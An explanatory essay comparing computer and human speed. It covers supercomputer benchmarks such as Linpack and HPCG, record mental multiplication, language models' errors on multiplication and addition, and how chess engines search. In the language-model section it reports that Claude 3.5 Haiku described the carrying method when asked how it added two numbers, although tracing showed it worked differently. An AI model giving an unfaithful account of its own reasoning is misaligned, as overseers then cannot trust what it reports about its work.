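# Do Computers Already Outperform Humans? Calculation Rate and the Human Brain

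## What a computer's speed and capacity mean

Electronic computers have outpaced people at arithmetic since the 1940s. Whether they outperform people more broadly is still disputed, in good part because comparisons use different measures. Some use calculations per second, while others use bits of information or scores on tasks, and a machine far ahead on one measure can be far behind on another. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody considers it more intelligent than a child, who can follow a story or find a lost shoe. Writers have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from hardware speed, including forecasts of a singularity, a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. The value of such conclusions depends first on what "speed" means, because engineers use the word for several quantities.

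### Operations, bits and memory

An operation is a step, such as adding two numbers, that we choose to treat as basic for a given purpose. Carlsmith (2020) counts floating-point operations in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for a philanthropic funder, and notes that each one consists of much simpler logical steps. Counting those logical steps instead would give a far larger number for the same machine doing the same work.

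A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. Adding 2.5 × 10³ to 1.2 × 10² takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does per second. Live Science's *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest* puts a home computer at roughly 5 trillion FLOP/s. Supercomputer speeds are easier to give in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or a billion billion).

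In the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A decimal digit picked at random carries about 3.3 bits, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. Engineers also use "bit" for a storage place that holds a 0 or a 1, and eight of those make a byte. A computer may therefore use 64 bits of storage to hold a random digit that carries only about 3.3 bits of information.

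*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, with about 45,000 identical processors. This machine is a useful example for explaining the remaining terms. Numerical precision is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number only about three, but the machine can calculate faster with shorter numbers. One LineShine processor reaches at most 60.3 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits and 241.2 trillion at 16 bits, so a FLOP/s figure without a stated precision is ambiguous by a factor of four even for this one chip.

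The clock rate is the frequency of the regular pulse that times the circuits' operations. Lockwood, whose online notes collect the public details of the machine, gives it as 1.55 billion ticks per second. The calculation rate of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s is much higher because the processor does many calculations on each tick. It has 304 cores, which are separate calculating units, and dividing the calculation rate by the clock rate and the number of cores gives 128 FLOPs per core per tick.

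Memory capacity is how much a machine can store, and memory bandwidth is how fast the stored numbers reach the calculating units. Each LineShine processor has 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 32 gigabytes (32 billion bytes) of fast memory, and the fast memory can hold 4 billion 64-bit numbers. It delivers about 4 trillion bytes, or 500 billion numbers, per second. At 60.3 trillion operations per second, the processor stays fully busy only if it uses each number it fetches in about 120 operations. The requirement is slightly higher in practice, because Lockwood lists a measured bandwidth about a tenth below the nominal one. Much real computing involves far fewer operations per number fetched. Carlsmith points out that calculating units sit idle when they can't get their data in time, and his own FLOP/s figures assume adequate memory and bandwidth.

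### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one step, or one chain of dependent steps, takes. Throughput is how much work a system completes per second, including work done in parallel. One hop across LineShine's network has a latency of 1.07 microseconds (millionths of a second). In that time, a single processor at full throughput could complete about 65 million FLOPs.

Suppose one worker does 1,000 steps a second, and a team has a million workers who each do one step a second. The team's throughput is a million steps a second, a thousand times the single worker's. But each of its steps takes a second rather than a thousandth of a second, so its latency is a thousand times worse.

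If both have to do a million unrelated sums, the team finishes in one second and the single worker in 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes. If the task is instead a chain of 1,000 sums, each starting from the previous answer, the single worker finishes in one second. The team needs 1,000 seconds because only one member can work at a time, so adding another million people would not help.

Most jobs mix chained and independent steps. Suppose a job has a million steps, of which 10,000, or 1%, form a chain and the rest are independent. The single worker again needs 1,000 seconds. The team finishes the independent steps in about a second but then spends 10,000 seconds on the chain, so it is ten times slower than the worker. They take the same time when the chain makes up about 0.1% of the job. Depending on the job, the team can be anywhere from a thousand times faster than the worker to a thousand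 times slower.

### How a supercomputer gets its score

The usual ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993. It uses a benchmark called Linpack, which times a machine as it solves a large system of linear equations. The coefficients are random numbers, so the solution itself has no use. In a very small system, such as x + y = 5 and 2x + 3y = 12, subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives y = 2, and substituting that into the first gives x = 3. Linpack uses the same procedure, called elimination, on a dense system of n equations with n unknowns, meaning that every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* gives the operation count as ⅔n³ plus smaller terms, with all operations at 64-bit precision. The score is this count divided by the running time.

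Anyone can check LineShine's score by hand. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give n as 37,647,359, and two thirds of n³ is 3.56 × 10²² operations. Lockwood gives the running time as 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. Dividing the operations by the time gives 2.198 exaFLOP/s, the score that kept LineShine in first place in the list TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November. Memory capacity limited the size of the problem. The coefficients alone take up 11.3 petabytes (quadrillion bytes), and Dongarra puts the whole machine's memory at roughly 13 petabytes.

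The rules specify the method as well as the problem. They exclude Strassen's method, which multiplies grids of numbers with fewer operations than the schoolbook way, and working at low precision first and then refining the result. Either shortcut can save time, but the score would no longer reflect a known number of 64-bit operations. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows the low-precision shortcut. According to IT-Online, LineShine ranked fourth there with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, while the American machine El Capitan led with 16.7. LineShine has no dedicated low-precision chips.

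Performance drops much more on HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), a benchmark that *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (Dongarra and Heroux, 2013) proposed as a companion to Linpack. HPCG also solves linear equations, but sparse ones, in which each unknown appears in only about 25 equations. Such systems arise when, for instance, the temperature at one point in a block of metal depends directly only on the temperatures at neighboring points. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22.00 petaFLOP/s, which is the highest score on the list and 1% of LineShine's Linpack score.

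| Speed in petaFLOP/s | LineShine | El Capitan | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 2,736 | 2,821 | 2,056 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 7,920 | 16,700 | 11,400 |
| Linpack, 64-bit | 2,198 | 1,809 | 1,353 |
| HPCG | 22.0 | 17.4 | 14.1 |

Memory traffic explains most of the gap between the last two rows. The HPCG project points out that doubling the size of a Linpack problem multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the reading and writing of memory by only four, so on a large problem the machine does many operations on each number it fetches. In HPCG, arithmetic and memory traffic grow at the same rate. A rough calculation supports this explanation. LineShine's 22 petaFLOP/s, divided among its 45,360 processors, is 485 billion FLOP/s each, and each processor's fast memory can supply about 500 billion numbers per second. That is about one operation per number, while running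 at full speed would require 120 operations per number.

The ranking of the machines also depends on the measure. El Capitan is ahead of LineShine on theoretical peak and mixed precision, but behind it on the other two measures. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, ranks ninth on Linpack, with a fifth of LineShine's score, but third on HPCG, with nearly three quarters of LineShine's score on that test.

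None of these figures is the true speed. HPCG's developers treat Linpack as an optimistic target that few scientific programs match, and HPCG as a lower bound for many of them. Linpack became the central benchmark partly by chance. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002) call the original "in some sense, an accident", because it was meant to help users of a software package estimate running times. In the late 1970s arithmetic was slow compared with moving data, so counting FLOPs gave a good measure of performance. As late as the early 1990s, Linpack rankings matched the rankings on full-scale applications well.

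By 2013 Dongarra and Heroux thought Linpack had come to match real programs poorly enough to mislead designers. Their example was Titan, the top-ranked machine in November 2012. Graphics chips did all the floating-point work in its Linpack run, but scientific programs newly moved to Titan typically ran on the ordinary processors and sent only selected parts to the graphics chips. The ranking also leaves out a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that most new computing equipment now goes to AI data centres that never enter it.

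### Neurons, synapses and spikes

An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals on branching extensions, and when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to the synapses, where the cell meets other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next cell's voltage up or down. Modellers often represent the expected size of that push as one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both cells. The brain has no common clock or Linpack score, but the arrival of one spike at one synapse, called a synaptic event, is probably the nearest thing it has to a countable step. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, or 1.5 million ticks of LineShine's clock, so the brain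 is more like the team of slow workers than the single fast one. It is unclear how many FLOPs correspond to a synaptic event. Neurons also signal through diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts, Carlsmith stresses how little anyone understands about how the brain processes information, and published estimates of its computing power in FLOP/s differ by orders of magnitude.

### Operations, information and task performance

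Asking whether a machine is faster than a brain can mean comparing the number of operations each performs, the amount of information each takes in or puts out, or how well each does some task. LineShine's Linpack run shows how much the first two measures can differ. The machine did 3.56 × 10²² operations to produce a list of 37.6 million 64-bit numbers. That list contains at most 2.4 billion bits, or about 149,000 bits per second of running time, so each bit of output took about 15 trillion operations.

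Task performance is separate from both. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. On this definition, what happens between input and output does not matter. A machine that used Strassen's method would solve the same equations with fewer operations and do the task no worse. A computer with a high rate of operations still cannot perform a task without suitable software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create.

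A calculator performs more operations than a child only if we count just the sums she does on purpose. If we count the synaptic events in her brain, she performs far more than the calculator, though she may still get a multiplication wrong.

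## Arithmetic by people, calculators and language models

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is a convenient first comparison because a person and a calculator can both do it and it has only one right answer. It is also one of the few tasks where we can count the steps a person deliberately takes.

### Counting the steps

To multiply two eight-digit numbers by the school method, we multiply the first number by each digit of the second, starting from the last, write the eight results in rows, each one place further to the left, and add up the columns. For 84,736,251 × 43,214,321, the last digit of the second number is 1, so the first row is 84,736,251. The next digit is 2, so the second row is 169,472,502, shifted one place. After eight rows and a final addition, the answer is 3,661,819,551,050,571.

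Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 one-digit products, because each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. The number of additions depends on the layout. The 64 products fall into 15 columns (units, tens, hundreds and so on). Adding up the columns takes 49 additions and carrying takes 14 more, which makes 63 additions and, with the products, 127 steps. The usual written layout needs roughly twice as many additions, because we carry once within each row and again when we add the rows.

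The school method needs n² one-digit products to multiply two n-digit numbers, so numbers twice as long need four times as many. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to replace every four products with three. Applying it repeatedly to eight-digit numbers reduces the products from 64 to about 27 but requires more additions. Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers* reports a still faster method for extremely large numbers, for which the school method is too slow to be useful. At eight digits these methods save little work, so 127 steps is a reasonable figure for what follows.

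### The human record

Aaryan Shukla of India holds the record for this task. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* gives his time as 2 minutes 35.41 seconds for ten multiplications, in Dubai on 6 December 2024. Under the rules for such attempts on the website *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, a computer picks the numbers at random and shows them on a screen, the clock keeps running between multiplications, and all ten answers must be right. The competitor may write down only the answer, but can write its digits in any order.

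Shukla averaged 15.5 seconds per multiplication, or 0.064 multiplications per second. Each multiplication takes 127 steps, so he did about eight steps a second, half of them one-digit products. Records for addition give similar rates. In 2019 Ramon Abella Villa of Spain added 100 one-digit numbers in an average of 14.7 seconds, including the time to write the answer, which is nearly seven additions a second. Shukla has also done ten sums, each of ten 10-digit numbers, in 78 seconds. That is between 11 and 12 one-digit additions a second, not counting carries. The limit for the world's best human calculators therefore seems to be about ten simple steps a second.

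Mental calculators are slower when they have only one chance. At Memoriad, an international contest, 57 people entered the eight-digit event in 2024. The winner took 218 seconds and made no mistakes, and another competitor finished in 185 seconds with a minor error, according to World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024). The gap between competition times and record attempts was even larger in division, and the site attributes it to the extra care competitors take to avoid errors.

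Now compare Shukla with one processor of the LineShine supercomputer. A processor typically needs a few clock ticks to multiply two numbers of this length. At 1.55 billion ticks per second, four ticks last 2.6 billionths of a second, so Shukla's latency is about six billion times longer. The gap in throughput is far larger, because the processor does many multiplications at once. If half of its 60.3 trillion FLOPs per second are multiplications, it completes 30 trillion of them a second, or about 470 trillion times his rate. (Products above roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ may be off by one in the last digit, because they slightly exceed what the 64-bit format can hold exactly.)

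Before electronic machines, the main way to raise throughput was to hire more people, called "computers". In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating new mathematical tables among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into worksheets, and several dozen computers only added and subtracted. Computing offices in the early 20th century used similar worksheets and mechanical desk calculators, and often had two people do the same calculation separately to catch errors. An office of 100 people as fast as Shukla could finish about six eight-digit multiplications a second, but each one would still take 15.5 seconds.

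### Why billions of neurons don't help

Eight steps a second seems surprisingly slow for an organ with 86 billion neurons. Each step takes more than 100 times as long as a spike. Remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 probably involves many neurons working in parallel, but nobody can assign the 64 products to 64 groups of neurons and compute them all at once. A person has to work through the steps one at a time, and the results have to pass through working memory, the small store that holds what we are currently thinking about.

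Most people can repeat back only about seven random digits after hearing them once. The eight rows of the school method contain up to 72 digits, which is why we do it on paper.

A processor's multiplication circuit has neither limitation. An eight-digit decimal number needs at most 27 binary digits. Multiplying two binary digits takes only a few transistors, since the result is 1 only if both digits are 1. The circuit has a separate set of transistors for each of the 27 × 27 = 729 pairs, so it produces all the products at practically the same time, and a network of adders then combines them. Many cheap pocket calculators go through the digits in sequence, as a person does, but they have circuits made for each step and reliable memory for the intermediate results.

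Expert calculators get around the memory limit mainly by changing the order of the steps. MentalMather's *The Scale of the Task* describes the criss-cross method, which produces one digit of the answer at a time. To multiply 47 × 36, a person starts with the units, 7 × 6 = 42, writes 2 and carries 4. The tens are the cross products plus the carry, 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so the person writes 9 and carries 4. The hundreds are 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, which makes the answer 1,692. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers still takes 64 products, but the running total for a column never has more than three digits, and the person can write down each digit of the answer immediately. MentalMather is an undated website and weak evidence for its claim that most champions work this way, but the method suits the record rules very well.

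Practice also makes the steps automatic. Shukla told Guinness World Records that he practised two or three hours a day, and four or five before a competition. He can't explain what happens in his head, because "it's so fast that you can't think".

The records give some evidence that people work serially and that memory slows them down. If every step took the same time, the number of one-digit products per second would stay constant however long the numbers were. The table shows this rate for Shukla and for Zacharias Dase, a 19th-century German mental calculator.

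| Calculator | Length of each number | Time per multiplication | One-digit products per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla | 5 digits | 5.2 seconds | 4.8 |
| Shukla | 8 digits | 15.5 seconds | 4.1 |
| Dase | 8 digits | 54 seconds | 1.2 |
| Dase | 20 digits | 6 minutes | 1.1 |
| Dase | 100 digits | 8¾ hours | 0.3 |

Shukla's rate falls only slightly between five and eight digits, as we would expect if he does the steps one at a time and has to remember little at once. Dase's rate drops to about a quarter when the numbers reach 100 digits. His times are rough because he calculated before the modern rules existed, and tiredness may explain part of the drop, since the 100-digit calculation took nearly nine hours.

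Training can greatly increase the number of digits a person can remember. In 2015 Lance Tschirhart of the United States recalled 456 digits that he had heard at one per second. According to World Mental Calculation, the most powerful technique for most such events is the memory palace, in which people imagine the items at places along a familiar route. A memory palace stores a fixed list, so it is probably much less useful for multiplication, where the running total changes several times a second.

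### Language models

The same mismatch between computing power and arithmetic appears inside computers. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. It computes each new token by combining the text so far with its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Each parameter in use takes about two FLOPs per token, one to multiply it by another number and one to add the result to a sum.

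Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, so it does about 44 billion FLOPs per token. Qwen models treat each digit as a separate token, so a 16-digit answer takes about 700 billion FLOPs, not counting those for reading the question. That is more than five billion FLOPs for each of the 127 steps in the school method. The processor carries out nearly all of those FLOPs correctly, but they are steps in predicting text, and the predicted digits may still be wrong.

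Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 10,000 multiplication problems to models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family, as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They scored each problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy fell steeply as this score rose, and was often close to zero above 100. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100, and two eight-digit numbers without zeros score 256. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so misreading doesn't explain the failures.

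Language models' wrong answers are often close to the right ones. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four. The models got between 25% and 61% right. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by 1.1% on average. In the tens column, 93% of its wrong digits matched the right digit in being even or odd, against 44% for random guessing. This pattern was much weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

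Such errors make sense if a model works out the rough size of a number separately from its exact digits. Bolton and colleagues cite earlier research in which models represented numbers as combinations of waves, with slow waves for size and fast ones for remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division when they traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

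### Why training doesn't produce the school method

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers and can draw on any earlier token at each layer. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a very small transformer with two layers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. When trained only on questions and answers, it got less than 1% of new products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model got about 81% of the individual digits right, because it learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never those in the middle. The units digit depends on a single pair of digits, whereas a middle digit depends on several pairs and on the carries from all the columns to its right.

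Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, the training examples began with the full row-by-row working, and the researchers removed it a little at a time until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer network then got 100% of test products right. In the second, they also trained the network to predict the total for each column, including the carry, and it reached 99%. The small network therefore had enough capacity, but it did not learn the method through ordinary training. Bai and colleagues found that the first network used a method quite close to criss-cross multiplication. Its first layer formed one-digit products and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each column.

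Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, in which each digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of two to six binary digits. By repeating that step, it got every test product right for numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Small transformers on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on longer numbers.

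Wei's network had a lot of help. The grid already contained all the one-digit products, the training examples showed correct individual steps, and the network could take as many steps as it needed, which was 4,106 for the longest numbers. Long multiplication is evidently easy for a system with a suitable workspace and enough time. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' result, since their transformer had only two layers and never learned to build such a workspace through ordinary training.

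Writing out the working gives a transformer more steps, but this helps only if each step is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a model with 10.6 million parameters split problems such as 983 × 43 into hundreds, tens and units and wrote out the partial products. It got the one-digit products and the zeros right. Then it had to add as many as nine partial results at once, without writing down a running total, which a person would also struggle to do. It failed on every multi-digit multiplication in the test, although it was nearly perfect at adding two numbers.

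### With and without a calculator

Current models do much better at multiplication when they can write at length before answering. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studied models that had seen worked solutions for only a minority of their training examples. At first, their most likely answer was almost always wrong. During reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, their accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from about zero to 100% as their answers grew longer.

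*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on nine kinds of numerical task, using numbers of up to 15 significant digits and telling the models not to use calculators. On multiplication, models that answered without lengthy reasoning averaged at most 60% of the digits correct before the first error. Those that reasoned at length did far better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on each hard calculation. The researchers could not rule out that some commercial models had used a tool undetected, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

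At 44 billion FLOPs per token, the figure for the Qwen model above, 5,000 to 30,000 tokens require 220 trillion to 1,320 trillion FLOPs. A home computer doing 5 trillion FLOP/s would need between 44 seconds and four and a half minutes for one calculation, even if it had enough memory to run the model at full speed. Shukla needs 15.5 seconds, though some of the calculations in the study were harder than his. Kreitner and colleagues also showed that much of this computation is avoidable. When they gave small models each number as a single token made from its binary digits, the models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

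Addition is easier, and the models in that study did it very well. But Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that accuracy drops on longer numbers. They asked models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Even at 20 digits, most models, including some from families that had won medals at international mathematics competitions, made a noticeable share of errors.

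Two kinds of mistake made up 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model in effect shifted one number sideways before adding. GPT-5, which reads long numbers in groups of three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. In the second, the model carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when it came to 10. These carrying errors looked independent, so the chance of making at least one grows with the number of difficult carries. If each difficult carry had a 1% chance of error, a sum with 20 of them would come out right only 82% of the time.

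Newer models have since replaced the 2025 models used in these tests, so the exact error rates are out of date. In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues wrote that commercial models had improved at arithmetic and often used tools for larger calculations, but still made mistakes.

Language models can run code to do arithmetic that they do badly on their own. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, and it usually wrote a few lines of Python code to do the addition. It was the only system in the study whose accuracy did not drop substantially on long numbers. It still made occasional errors, either because it didn't run any code or because it copied the result wrongly, and people make the same two mistakes with pocket calculators.

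## Chess programs and the number of positions searched

Long multiplication takes a fixed number of steps, so a machine that does more steps per second gets the same answer sooner. Chess has too many positions for any player to examine them all. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷, and a machine that examined 200 million a second would need more than 10³¹ years to finish. A player therefore has to choose which positions to look at and judge them without knowing how the game would end. People and programs differ enormously in how many positions they examine, so chess is a good test of whether a higher rate explains a win.

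### How a program searches

Most chess programs follow a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949, as Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*. The program builds a branching tree of moves by listing its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. At some depth it stops, and a part of the program called the evaluation function gives each final position a score, usually measured in pawns.

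The program then works backwards from the scores, using a rule called minimax. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth +4 and −5 to White, and after the second they lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −5 and the second 0. White should play the second move, even though the first could lead to the highest score.

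A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), so the number of positions grows about thirtyfold with each move ahead. There are 30 positions after one move, 900 after two (one by each side), and 810,000 after four. After twelve moves, six by each side, there are about 5.3 × 10¹⁷, which would take 84 years to search at 200 million a second.

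A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work. Suppose the program in the example above has already found that White's second move guarantees a score of 0. When it looks at the first move and finds the reply worth −5, it can skip the other replies, because that one already makes the first move worse than the second. The program saves nothing if it examines the worst moves first, but if it examines the best moves first, it can search about twice as deep with the same effort. Searching twelve moves deep then takes about 729 million positions, as six did before, and under four seconds.

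How well a program plays also depends on where its search stops. If it stops just after a queen has captured a defended pawn, the score includes the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen. Programs therefore keep following captures until the exchange is over, which usually requires searching two to four times as many positions. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with this extension played as well as one without it that searched four moves deeper. Searching four moves deeper can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, so a program without the extension could need to search hundreds of times as many positions to play equally well.

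### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Early chess programs were designed to imitate human thinking. In the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 showed that emphasizing speed might work better, and for the next two decades the leading machines were mostly the fast ones. Belle, a machine built only for chess, reached national master level in the early 1980s. Hsu designed a successor, Deep Thought, partly to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. It was playing at grandmaster level by 1988.

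IBM's Deep Blue followed in the 1990s. In its 1997 version, 30 ordinary processors controlled 480 of Hsu's custom chips. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and the whole machine sustained about 200 million. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Hsu equates the machine's speed to about 8 trillion operations per second. At three minutes per move, Deep Blue searched nearly 40 billion positions each time. It generally looked about 12 moves ahead, and about 40 along forcing lines, in which one side has little choice. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match.

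Speed made this possible, but Hsu did not think it was enough. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. That match was level after four games, but by then he had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. For the rematch, the team put as much chess knowledge as possible into the chips and treated speed as secondary. They also made it possible to adjust the weight of each evaluation feature between games. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge. Six games are too few to separate the effect of the new knowledge from that of the new hardware.

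Kasparov examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a post on the website of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, estimates that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that the number was probably about 100 positions, according to VentureBeat. Both figures are rough estimates. Grandmasters also consider their moves one at a time, as *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) notes, citing research on the psychology of chess. If Kasparov looked at 400 positions per move, Deep Blue looked at 100 million times as many and won by a single point. Kasparov must have been far better at choosing positions, judging them, or both.

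People need time to do this well. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes for each player, but none did so at normal tournament speed until 11 years later. Hsu also reports that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4½–1½ to a program on a personal computer in fast games and beat the same program 1½–½ in slow ones.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

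In 2018 a program won a long match while searching a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponent. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. (The figures of 80,000 and 70 million that some accounts give come from a shorter match a year earlier, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.)

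The two programs judged positions differently. Stockfish at the time added up features that people had selected, such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. AlphaZero used a neural network, trained on 44 million games against itself, to estimate the likely result and how promising each legal move was. Its search repeatedly followed a line of play from the current position, preferring moves that the network rated highly, that had led to good positions so far and that it had not yet tried often. It then evaluated the position at the end of the line and averaged the result into the value of every move that led there. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest error up the tree.

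AlphaZero's advantage was clear but not huge. It scored 57%, counting a draw as half a point. That is a lead of about 50 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By comparison, a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 76%.

Speed still mattered for AlphaZero. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was searching about a ten-thousandth as many positions, but chess24 reported that it lost with a thirtieth of the time. Stockfish, running on ordinary processors, searched less than a third as many positions per second as Deep Blue had. The two never played each other, but Stockfish was almost certainly much stronger.

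### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, went further and left out the search, so their program doesn't work through the opponent's replies. They took positions from 10 million games between people and used a newer version, Stockfish 16, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The program uses this network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest prediction.

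In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. Memorised positions can't explain the result, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. The two ratings are hard to compare because they come from different groups of opponents, and even the best human players make simple mistakes in blitz.

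The program also depended on search indirectly, because Stockfish had searched to produce the training estimates. That took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. AlphaZero's training also took a lot of computation, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for about nine hours. A match game needed four such chips for a little over three hours, so the training took as much chip time as more than 3,000 match games. Counting only the positions searched during a game leaves out all this computation, as well as Kasparov's years of practice.

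Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The versions of each program differed only in how much they searched. One played the network's first choice of move, another evaluated the position after every legal move, and the third did a full search of 400 steps. The table gives their ratings, which are comparable only within this tournament.

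| Positions evaluated per move | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1777 | 2292 |
| About 30 | 1992 | 2418 |
| About 400 | 2470 | 2858 |

Each program became much stronger as it evaluated more positions. But Leela with a single evaluation was 300 points stronger than AlphaZero with 30 evaluations. The number of positions evaluated predicts strength when the network and how it is used stay the same, but it can be a very poor guide when they change.

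Stockfish 16 shows the same thing with its network unchanged. One version spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, about 1.5 seconds in total. The other had 1.5 seconds for the whole position and could divide that time freely among the moves. The second version was 224 points stronger, enough for an expected score of 78% against the first.

### Counting arithmetic instead of positions

Positions may be the wrong thing to count, since AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each one. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) put one evaluation by AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations. That equals its 27.6 million parameters times the 64 squares of the board, so they seem to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counting them separately gives about 3.5 billion FLOPs per evaluation. At 60,000 positions per second, AlphaZero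 did up to 210 trillion FLOP/s.

The estimate for Stockfish is rougher. It ran on 44 processor cores, so each core handled about 1.4 million positions per second. At a typical clock rate of 3 billion ticks per second, a core had about 2,200 ticks for each position. Even at four operations per tick, that is fewer than 10,000 operations per position, or about 500 billion per second for the whole machine. Few would have been floating-point operations, because Stockfish worked mostly with whole numbers.

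The objection is therefore correct about the match. Stockfish searched a thousand times as many positions as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero did roughly 400 times as much arithmetic, so faster calculation could explain its win.

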